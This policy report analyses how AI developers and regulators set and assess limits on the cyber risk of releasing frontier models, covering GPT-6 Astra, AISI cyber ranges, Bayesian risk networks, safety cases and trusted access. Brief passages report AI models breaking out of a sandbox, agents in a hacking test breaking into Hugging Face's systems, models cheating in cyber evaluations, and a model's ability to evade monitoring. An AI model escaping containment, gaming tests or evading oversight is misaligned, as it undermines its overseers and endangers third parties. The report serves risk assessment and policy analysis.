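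Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. A public roadmap lists safety goals, which the company calls nonbinding. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report that considers capabilities, threats and safeguards together and assesses the overall level of risk, with outside review in some circumstances. This approach addresses the actual risk more directly, but it makes the company harder to hold to account. Outsiders had some chance of checking whether Anthropic had kept an if-then promise, but it is almost impossible for the company to fail an overall assessment that has no stated limit.

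### The release of GPT-6 Astra

The first real test of OpenAI's Critical level came on 6 August 2026, when the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not specified them and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

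OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after agents taking one of its hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI then paused any Astra work that did not meet new security requirements, as Help Net Security reported, and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted one on 28 August.

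On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced both that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Until then the company had said only that it could not rule Critical out, so it is unclear whether the instruction to halt ever took effect. The announcement does not mention an updated framework, but it comes close to stating the missing standard with two requirements, neither of which includes a number. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets from start to finish, and must "rapidly detect and contain" seriously harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

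The evidence for the rating is strong, though the definition is open to dispute. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts gave the model a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, but no ideas of their own. After 29 hours it had found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and broken out of its sandbox. That copy lacked some standard protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. It also took over a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

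Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model. Irregular saw successful attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but none on a fully hardened target. Whether these results amount to "many hardened" systems is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

For Astra's release, OpenAI built on the layers of protection it had used for GPT-5.6. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra without the other layers refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Accounts that look risky get a version that refuses most dual-use requests. A new monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop the model if it exceeds its instructions. However, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra has abilities that could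 help it evade monitoring.

OpenAI released its Astra model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reported that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would get it over the following days. The widely released version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code, but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw.

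OpenAI limited the more advanced abilities to a small group of testers at first, and then to verified defenders through a trusted access scheme called Daybreak Blue. In the company's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. A specialised security model followed in November, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Although Astra had crossed the highest threshold in OpenAI's policy, many paying customers could use it within days, with much of its hacking ability blocked.

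### Triggers and limits

The Critical threshold led OpenAI to delay Astra, tighten its own security and restrict some uses. But while the threshold triggered safeguards, it set no limit on residual risk, the risk that remains once they are in place. With such a limit, the company could judge when the safeguards are still not enough.

Koessler and colleagues describe a method for choosing a capability threshold and its safeguards together, so that the remaining risk stays below a stated level. OpenAI's policy also pairs thresholds with safeguards, but it doesn't state a level of acceptable risk. Its test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When the current version of the policy appeared in 2025, the blogger ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the test has almost no content, because sufficiently minimizing the risk would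 be enough at any level of danger.

The Astra decision supports this criticism. The OpenAI system card lists three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of the international financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. The company considered whether Astra would make each attack easier or cheaper, but the card gives no probability for any of them. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, advised that the safeguards were sufficient, and the company's leadership agreed. They may well have been right, but an outsider who wanted to dispute the decision would have no figure to challenge.

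OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to choose, for every safeguard, a measure of how well it works and a score it must reach. Those scores could serve as limits. If OpenAI published them before testing a model, outsiders could check the results against them, as HSE's inspectors could with exposure limits. Attackers would also learn much less from a required score than from a description of the safeguard's weak points.

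The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions should slow a race to the bottom, but OpenAI's requirements can still drop part of the way toward a competitor's, whereas a limit on risk to the public would normally stay the same regardless of what a competitor did.

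With open weights, a threshold that triggers more safeguards comes much closer to being a limit on release. Under OpenAI's policy, releasing weights can require a fresh assessment, and testing should include training the model further, as an attacker might. Classifiers and account bans do not work on downloaded copies, so a developer should not release the weights of a model that is safe only with those protections. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can nearly always add another safeguard, and someone still has to decide when to stop adding them and release the model.

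## Estimating the cyber risk of a release

To know when a model has enough safeguards, a developer needs to estimate the remaining risk, and test scores provide only part of that estimate.

### From a test score to expected damage

Analysts can start by estimating the risk from each type of attacker separately, and then add the results. A state hacking unit, a criminal gang and a beginner have different targets and lack different skills, so the same model helps them by different amounts.

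For each type, they break an attack into stages and estimate the chance of success at each one. For example, a hypothetical gang gets into a company's network in 20% of its attempts. Once inside, it takes control of the important systems half the time, and in 20% of those cases it causes serious damage before defenders stop it. Multiplying the three figures gives an overall success rate of 2%.

A test score suggests how much a model would help at one stage of an attack. If a new model raised the gang's chance of taking control from 50% to 75%, the overall success rate would rise to 3%. Even a model that never failed at that stage could raise the overall rate only to 4%, because the gang would still usually fail to get in or be caught before doing much damage.

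A model can also increase the number of attackers and how often they try, since work that once needed skilled staff becomes cheap. The last step is to multiply the number of successful attacks by the average damage. The figures in this example are invented, and each covers one year:

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 40 | 60 |
| Attempts per group | 5 | 10 |
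| Chance of success per attempt | 2% | 3% |
| Successful attacks | 4 | 18 |
| Average damage per successful attack | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected damage | $200 million | $900 million |

The release adds $700 million a year to expected damage. This is an average, so damage in some years would be much higher or lower. If a regulator allowed at most $500 million in added damage, the model would fail. But if the success rate stayed at 2% after release, total expected damage would be $600 million, the added damage would be $400 million, and the model would pass.

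The decision depends on a difference of one percentage point in the success rate, and tests can rarely measure the rate that precisely. In 100 attempts, a tester would expect two successes at the lower rate and three at the higher one, but chance could easily produce either result at either rate. A tester would need more than a thousand attempts, all on targets that resembled real ones, to distinguish the two rates with reasonable confidence.

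Testers can at least measure a success rate, but the number of attackers depends on criminals' decisions, and the damage depends on their victims. With the success rate at 3%, the release would still pass if 46 groups used the model instead of 60, or if the average attack cost $35 million instead of $50 million. Small errors also compound. If all four true values after release were 20% lower than the table shows, the expected damage would be about $370 million, and if they were all 20% higher, it would be about $1.9 billion.

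The average can also hide rare disasters. Suppose 1 successful attack in 100 cost $5 billion instead of $50 million. The average cost would roughly double, to about $100 million. Yet with four successful attacks a year before the release, a disaster of that size would happen only about once in 25 years, so ten years of records would probably not include one.

An estimate of $490 million against a limit of $500 million is therefore weak evidence that a release is safe enough. A regulator would learn more from repeating the calculation with every plausible set of inputs. If the release passed or failed in nearly all of them, the imprecision wouldn't matter much. If the result kept changing, the developer could begin with fewer users while analysts studied the inputs that affected it most.

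### Updating the estimate with new evidence

One way to handle this uncertainty is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables that gives a probability for each state a variable could be in. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using such networks to set and monitor limits on cyber risk. Their main criticism of companies' thresholds is that most treat danger as a yes-or-no matter, with no probabilities attached.

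Arrows in the diagram show which variables influence which. The analyst gives a starting probability to each variable at the beginning of a chain, then states how each later variable's probabilities depend on the variables before it. When new evidence changes one variable, software recalculates all the others.

The invented release shows how a test result changes the estimate. Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that the model raises attackers' success rate to 3%, and a 70% chance that it leaves the rate at 2%. The average is 2.3%, which means $490 million in added damage, just inside the limit. They then give the model a test that 80% of models with the stronger ability and 20% of models without it would pass. If the model passes, the 30% chance rises to 63%, and the added damage rises to about $590 million. If it fails, the chance drops to about 10% and the added damage to about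 $430 million.

In this example, one test result changes which side of the risk threshold the release falls on, because the analysts assumed that the test was right 80% of the time. A critic can see that assumption, dispute it and recalculate. This openness is probably the method's main advantage over an expert panel that simply rates the risk "high".

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or other access. They start with a broad sample threshold, which a model would cross if it changed attackers' methods faster than defenders could cope. They then narrow the threshold to deceptive messages and identify measurable variables. These include how well the model writes, how believable the message is, who is sending it, how many messages the defenders' filters catch and how quickly the defenders adapt. The network's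 final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

Data already exist for some of these variables. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues that the Berkeley team cites, 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages from a fully automated AI system. Messages from human experts did about as well, while the rate for ordinary phishing messages was 12%. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

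Out of 1,000 AI-written messages, about 540 would get a click with no filter, but only about 15 would if a filter first caught 97.25% of them. This calculation assumes that these two results would hold outside the experiment, which is doubtful. Even so, an estimate based only on the model's writing ability could be badly wrong, because the actual risk also depends on how many organisations use good filters.

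New evidence for the network can come from capability tests, attempts to get past safeguards, reports on criminals' activities, counts of past attacks and studies of how employees respond. Where data are scarce, experts estimate the probabilities. Each estimate counts as a certain number of real observations, so real data can gradually outweigh it.

However, historical data can be misleading. An industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, but the increase alone does not show what AI contributed, because the period began more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products.

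Estimates of damage vary even more. The FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and similar fraud in 2024, with reported losses of just over $70 million, or about $360 per complaint. In 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a single month, and demanded up to $500,000. Analysts need a separate estimate for each kind of attack, because an average across both would describe neither. The extortion case also suggests that the invented figure of 10 attempts a year may be far too low for some criminals.

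The phishing network is an illustration and is not ready to be used in deciding whether a company should release a model. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method yet exists for turning test results into probabilities. They recommend starting with small networks for narrow questions and having experts check the structure and the numbers. Developers, evaluators and regulators would also need better incident data, shared descriptions of likely attacks and agreed ways to collect expert estimates. Someone must decide beforehand which probabilities will trigger closer monitoring or limits on release. The network cannot be used to determine which risks are intolerable. Jackson and colleagues regard that as a question for society.

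Other quantitative work is at a similarly early stage. A 2025 model by Barrett and colleagues, which the Berkeley team discusses, applies Bayesian networks to a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Such models often record each step as either a success or a failure, which leaves out partial successes. Another 2025 framework, by Wisakanto and colleagues, breaks the path to harm into steps but is still partly qualitative.

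Some companies have put numbers on how much a model helps attackers. Magic, a developer of AI coding tools, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and an early OpenAI draft suggested a doubling of attackers' productivity. Neither number is an estimate of risk, because the effect on attacks depends on what limits the attackers. A tenfold fall in cost could multiply attempts by ten if attackers are short of money, but it might change very little if they are short of suitable targets.

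### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The best public evidence for one part of the risk estimate comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that testers build for a model to attack. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a range called The Last Ones. The model took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the range's 32 steps across all ten, compared with an average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

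AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced a better score. It did not complete a second range, which simulated industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office-computing part, so the test provided little evidence of its ability to attack the equipment. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which completed both ranges.

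By December the institute had a much harder test, a range called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. A US security firm helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. To succeed, a model had to start with no login details and gain administrator control of the research department's systems.

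As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains, the designers had not deliberately planted a route through the network, as they had in April, so each model had to find its own. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The results, with run counts from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and median times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), were:

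| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The change since April is clear even with so few runs. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a rate of at least about 74%, though only on this network and under the same conditions.

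### What the ranges leave out

Those conditions matter a great deal for estimating harm. The ranges mainly measure the middle stage of the gang example, in which an attacker with some access to a network takes control of it. The Last Ones was designed to start at that stage. In Zero Energy, a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Like the April range, Zero Energy had nobody watching for an attack and responding to it.

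Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, which makes it more realistic than the April range. But AISI switched off some of Windows' built-in security because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations now depend on. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, as cautioning that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

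Other conditions could make the results too low. Haigh noted that many live company networks may be less secure than the simulated one. AISI regards the results as a minimum, and a larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding the model might improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but that figure is necessary for calculating the risk because many criminals would work alongside a model.

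The low cost of a run is the result most relevant to the number of attempts. At the median price, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. A gang that demands $500,000 from each victim could easily afford that, so the price of computing will not limit it much. It would still have to get past the model's safeguards, find victims and gain access to their networks. AISI tested the model with its safeguards off, so its results measure what the model can do, and a member of the public using the released version would get much less help.

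Different tests can also give quite different impressions of the same model. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company reports its results by difficulty:

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy challenges on real systems | 14% | 63% |
| Medium challenges on real systems | 15% | 30% |
| Hard challenges on real systems | 17% | 39% |
| Elite challenges on real systems | 0% | 0% |
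| Longer attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Astra's success rate was 4.5 times its predecessor's on the easy challenges but only twice as high on the medium ones. Astra also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are not a reliable guide to how difficult the tasks are for a model. An analyst estimating how much Astra would raise a real gang's success rate would have no obvious reason to choose one of these ratios over another.

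Scores can also mislead when models cheat. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If testers don't catch the cheating, a model can get credit for a skill it did not use.

Data on actual attacks can help correct an estimate based on tests. Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. An AI-powered attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions left some of its online services down for days. But these reports are limited evidence about the risk of any one release. An increase in reports can partly reflect better detection, and a count does not show how many attempts failed, what the damage cost or which models the attackers used.

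The incidents and the tests suggest that older estimates are now too low. The NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The same should apply to estimates of the risk from releasing a model.

### Safety cases

A developer without a reliable risk figure can still make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear, aviation and railway companies already use safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which has co-authors from the UK institute, presents an early version for offensive cyber capabilities.

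The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into narrower claims that are specific enough to test. One such claim is that the model could not help a person without technical expertise attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer chooses tasks that require the same skills as such an attack and tests whether the model raises a non-expert's performance to an apprentice's level. Testing starts with the easiest ways to cause harm, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

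At each step the developer has to write down its assumptions, for instance that its list of possible attacks is complete and that the test tasks resemble real ones. It also records how the argument could be wrong. A reviewer can then challenge a particular assumption instead of having to accept or reject the developer's overall judgment.

Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so for these the template instead requires the developer to monitor how people use the model after release, revise the safety case when it learns of a new danger and show that it can respond. This works much less well for open weights, so Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for an open-weight model may need more foresight.

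They chose not to set a numerical limit on risk because they thought nobody could yet evaluate one reliably, and that connecting test scores to it would suggest a rigour that did not exist. Just over a year later, Jackson and colleagues argued that words such as "significant" leave companies too much room for interpretation. A safety case could accommodate both concerns by including a Bayesian network as evidence for one of its claims. Reviewers would see the numbers and the assumptions behind them, but the decision would not depend on the total alone.

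The 2024 template relies on inability, the argument that a model is too weak to cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. To support this argument, testers have to give the model every reasonable chance to succeed, including enough computing power. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes which tasks AI agents can solve, so a model might fail a test only because the testers stopped it too soon.

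This argument no longer works for the most capable models. OpenAI could hardly claim that Astra lacks dangerous cyber abilities after giving it the company's highest rating, and the Zero Energy results also count against that claim. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards keep attackers from using these abilities. AISI published an example of such a safety case in May 2025.

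OpenAI's system card for Astra and Anthropic's regular risk reports contain many parts of a safety case, but each company chooses the level of risk its own argument has to meet. Goemans and colleagues assumed that someone outside the safety case would set that level after weighing the model's benefits and dangers.

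## Defenders' benefits and what attackers could get anyway

A regulator that counted only the damage a model might do would block some releases that make people safer. It would also blame some developers for attacks that criminals could have carried out with another company's model.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what attackers could do without it. The invented release in the previous section added $700 million a year to expected damage, compared with the year before. But attackers' options would have grown even without the release. If another developer was going to publish an equally capable model six months later, this release would account for about half of the first year's extra damage, or $350 million.

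Net risk also subtracts the harm that defenders prevent by using the model. If they prevented $400 million of damage in that year, the net risk would be minus $50 million, and the release would do more good than harm. This is the same model that added $700 million, and the rest of the calculation depends on guesses about a rival's plans and how diligent defenders will be.

A net figure can also hide who gains and who loses. If banks avoid $400 million in damage while hospitals suffer an extra $350 million, the net figure shows only a $50 million benefit. HSE's principle that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of protection would rule out some releases that have a net benefit.

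People who favour quick release usually argue that attackers will soon have equally good tools whatever any one company does. They conclude that delay does more harm than good, since defenders gain from early access. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, OpenAI wants to equip trusted defenders faster than their adversaries can adapt, a policy it calls "controlled acceleration". The R Street Institute, a US free-market think tank, would go further and let the market decide who gets the best models. In its example, a bank and an attacker have the same model, but the bank can scan its own source code directly, and once it patches a flaw, the attacker can no longer use it.

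### How soon attackers catch up

Attackers can easily remove the safeguards on open-weight models, so the best of these models show roughly what capabilities attackers can get anyway. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it only matched the older Opus 4.5.

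Open models can also be much cheaper. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the big jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the US government's AI testing centre, gave a partial answer in July. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took over The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, little more than three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. But when the testers gave it 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Attackers therefore caught up much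 sooner in one skill than in the other, a difference that a single figure for the lag would hide.

Moonshot has tried to limit the hacking ability of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before publishing the weights in early November, it removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks but kept general coding, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The removal doubled the failure rate, but the model still beat its predecessor. That fits the view of Carlini and colleagues that hacking skill comes largely from general coding and reasoning. Users who download the weights can also train the model further on the missing material.

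Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a marginal test, but the baseline is too generous if the frontier includes closed models. The test should compare a release with what attackers can actually use, because an attacker who cannot get past Astra's safeguards gains a great deal from a somewhat weaker open model with no effective safeguards.

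Skilled attackers may not need to wait for new models. Uren (2026), in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, an issue of the Risky Business newsletter, describes an experiment by Niels Provos, a former Google engineer. Provos built software to direct older commercial and open-weight models, and used it to rediscover flaws that Mythos had found. Uren concludes that experts with older models are not as far behind novices with Mythos as they seem, and that holding a model back for 90 days would probably achieve less than people hope. The R Street Institute reports that the security company Aisle ran eight cheap open models, smaller than those Provos used, on the relevant code, and all eight detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities.

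Both results probably overstate how far attackers had caught up. A flaw is easier to spot when someone has already picked out the code that contains it, and a model that can detect a flaw may not be able to exploit it, as Kimi K3's score of 0 out of 41 shows. Newer models also still make a large difference when experts use them. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found more than five times as many Linux flaws of one type in October as GPT-5.6 Sol had found in July, even though developers had been strengthening the code in between.

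Restricting a model therefore mainly holds back unskilled attackers, and only for some months. The restriction is less effective if a rival developer is less cautious. Uren points out that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, while OpenAI offered GPT-5.5, a model of similar ability, to all its customers and relied on safeguards.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Defenders with early access have found many software flaws. Anthropic reported in May that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

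GPT-6 Cyber, the version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security research, has a similar record. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. It also helped them build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of Android and of the operating systems on many cloud servers.

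Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how AI agents searched Linux for bugs. They first picked out the 7% of the code that matters for security and that users with few privileges can reach. Within 12 hours other agents had listed 2,308 possible bugs, and further agents reproduced 1,724 of them and tried to exploit the most promising. This produced 948 exploits, each of which gives full control of a machine to someone who already has a limited account on it. The whole run cost $1.2 million, or $1,279 per exploit. Hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for one exploit of this kind, so finding them with the model costs far less, and it would for an attacker with the same model too.

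Discovering a flaw protects nobody until the software's maintainers write a patch and users install it. When the Linux project ended after ten days, 61 of the flaws had patches in the main version of the kernel, and patches for another 43 were in preparation. OpenAI sent the maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, which they still had to assess. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a report that the software's owners had patched everything. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* seems to contradict this, reporting that Mozilla had only begun to release its fixes.

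The gap is clearest in open-source software, where volunteers do much of the repair work. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models find there, and Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the count from May:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
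| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month over this period, while Anthropic reported about 650. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The patch count may miss some unannounced patches, and some of the reports may be false alarms. Still, several maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to slow down. By November, Anthropic's models had listed almost 38,000 possible flaws, and people had reviewed only about 6,400 of them.

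Companies that own their code can fix flaws faster. Customers of an Anthropic scanning tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. OpenAI reported in June that users of its scanning tool had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed since March.

The Opus 4.7 example exposes a weakness in the case for release. An analyst who subtracts what attackers could do without the new model also has to subtract what defenders could do without it. If experts with older models can find most of the same flaws, as Provos's experiment suggests, then a new model gives both attackers and expert defenders less.

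### What a head start is worth

Suppose a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and maintainers can fix 100 a month. If the developer gives defenders the model three months before everyone else, 700 flaws will still be unpatched when attackers get the model. With a six-month head start, 400 will remain.

Users also have to install the patches. If each one takes two months to reach most machines, only the patches from the first month will have arrived after three months:

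| Head start | Flaws without a patch | Flaws still open on most machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Three months | 700 | 900 |
| Six months | 400 | 600 |

In both of the lower rows, 200 flaws have a patch that most machines have not installed. These may be the most dangerous flaws, because a published patch shows attackers where to look. OpenAI expects that even less capable models may be able to write exploits for disclosed flaws, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*. If so, an attacker could exploit those 200 flaws without the new model. Infobae reports that OpenAI advises treating an out-of-date machine as already controlled by a well-resourced attacker.

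The speed of repair matters as much as the length of the head start. If maintainers fixed 200 flaws a month, three months would leave 400 without a patch, the same as six months at the old rate. But 800 would still be open on most machines unless users also installed patches faster. Uren reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA was considering giving government bodies as little as three days, instead of three weeks, to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

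Nobody can extend a head start indefinitely. If open models catch up after 4 to 7 months, 300 to 600 of the invented flaws will still lack a patch, whatever the developer does with its own model. Other people also find some of the same flaws in the meantime. Of the 948 Linux flaws, 588 were previously unknown, so somebody else had already found the other 360. Garrity counted 18 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

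These figures support delaying release by some months, provided that defenders have the model and use the time to make repairs. Each further month of delay does less to hold attackers back, while still keeping the model from other defenders. The case for release therefore grows stronger with time, but it doesn't show that a developer should skip the head start, because defenders can use six months to make repairs even if attackers are certain to catch up by the end of them.

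### The ratchet objection

Comparing each release with what is already available is flawed because the baseline keeps changing, which is not apparent from any single release. In 2025 OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss, after training a copy to behave maliciously and concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call this approach sensible on its face but based on a moving target. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

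If "substantially" meant more than 10%, ten releases in a row could each be 10% more dangerous than the last and still pass. The tenth would be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original model. The test sets no limit on the total increase, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. It would therefore loosen the rules over time, unlike the ratchet in British nuclear regulation, which tightened them.

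Moonshot's rule has the same problem, and other companies' releases can loosen it. When OpenAI releases a stronger model behind safeguards, the frontier moves, and Moonshot can publish the weights of a more capable model without breaking its rule.

A regulator could keep the marginal test and add a fixed limit on total annual damage. Suppose AI-assisted attacks cause $1 billion of damage a year, each release raises that figure by 10%, and the regulator has set a limit of $2 billion. The first seven releases would bring the total to about $1.95 billion. The eighth would pass the marginal test but push the total to $2.14 billion, so the developer would have to wait, add safeguards or restrict access. If defenders meanwhile reduced the damage enough, the release could go ahead.

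The marginal test would still help catch a single model that raises risk sharply while total risk is low. A fixed limit is compatible with the proposal in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) that more capable models should have to meet stricter conditions before anyone publishes their weights, and that precedent should not count as a reason to publish.

An open model from another country, which the regulator can't control, could push total damage past the $2 billion limit. A strict regulator would then have to block every further release, including those that mostly help defenders. It would make more sense to allow releases above the limit only if they are expected to prevent more damage than they cause. The decision would then depend on the developer's evidence of benefit, which should be based on patches that users have installed, because almost any powerful model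 would look beneficial if judged by the number of vulnerabilities it finds.

### Trusted access

A developer can separate the benefits from the risks to some extent by choosing who gets access. In the invented release, general access added $350 million of damage and prevented $400 million, a net reduction of $50 million. Suppose that releasing only to vetted users would prevent $250 million of damage and add $30 million through stolen accounts and dishonest users. The net reduction would then be $220 million, even though defenders without access would lose $150 million of protection.

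OpenAI's Daybreak programme grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber, through which OpenAI had offered a security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and gives them general models without the outer layer of filters, for work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red offers specially trained models to people who have permission to test systems by attacking them.

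The company measured how often each version completed requests for advanced work such as linking several exploits together or bypassing a login:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access barely changed the result in August because the model had learned to refuse such requests even without the filters. Blue access made far more difference to Astra in September, at least for proof-of-concept exploits.

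OpenAI verifies users' identity, has them make legal declarations about their work, limits what they may use the models for and then monitors them. Since September it has required individual members to log in with a physical security key, which makes stolen passwords much less useful. GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected Red customers, with wider access to follow. Requests through its programming interface must come from approved networks by default, and OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has permission to do, the International Business Times reports. Anthropic also lets security professionals apply to use its models without certain safeguards.

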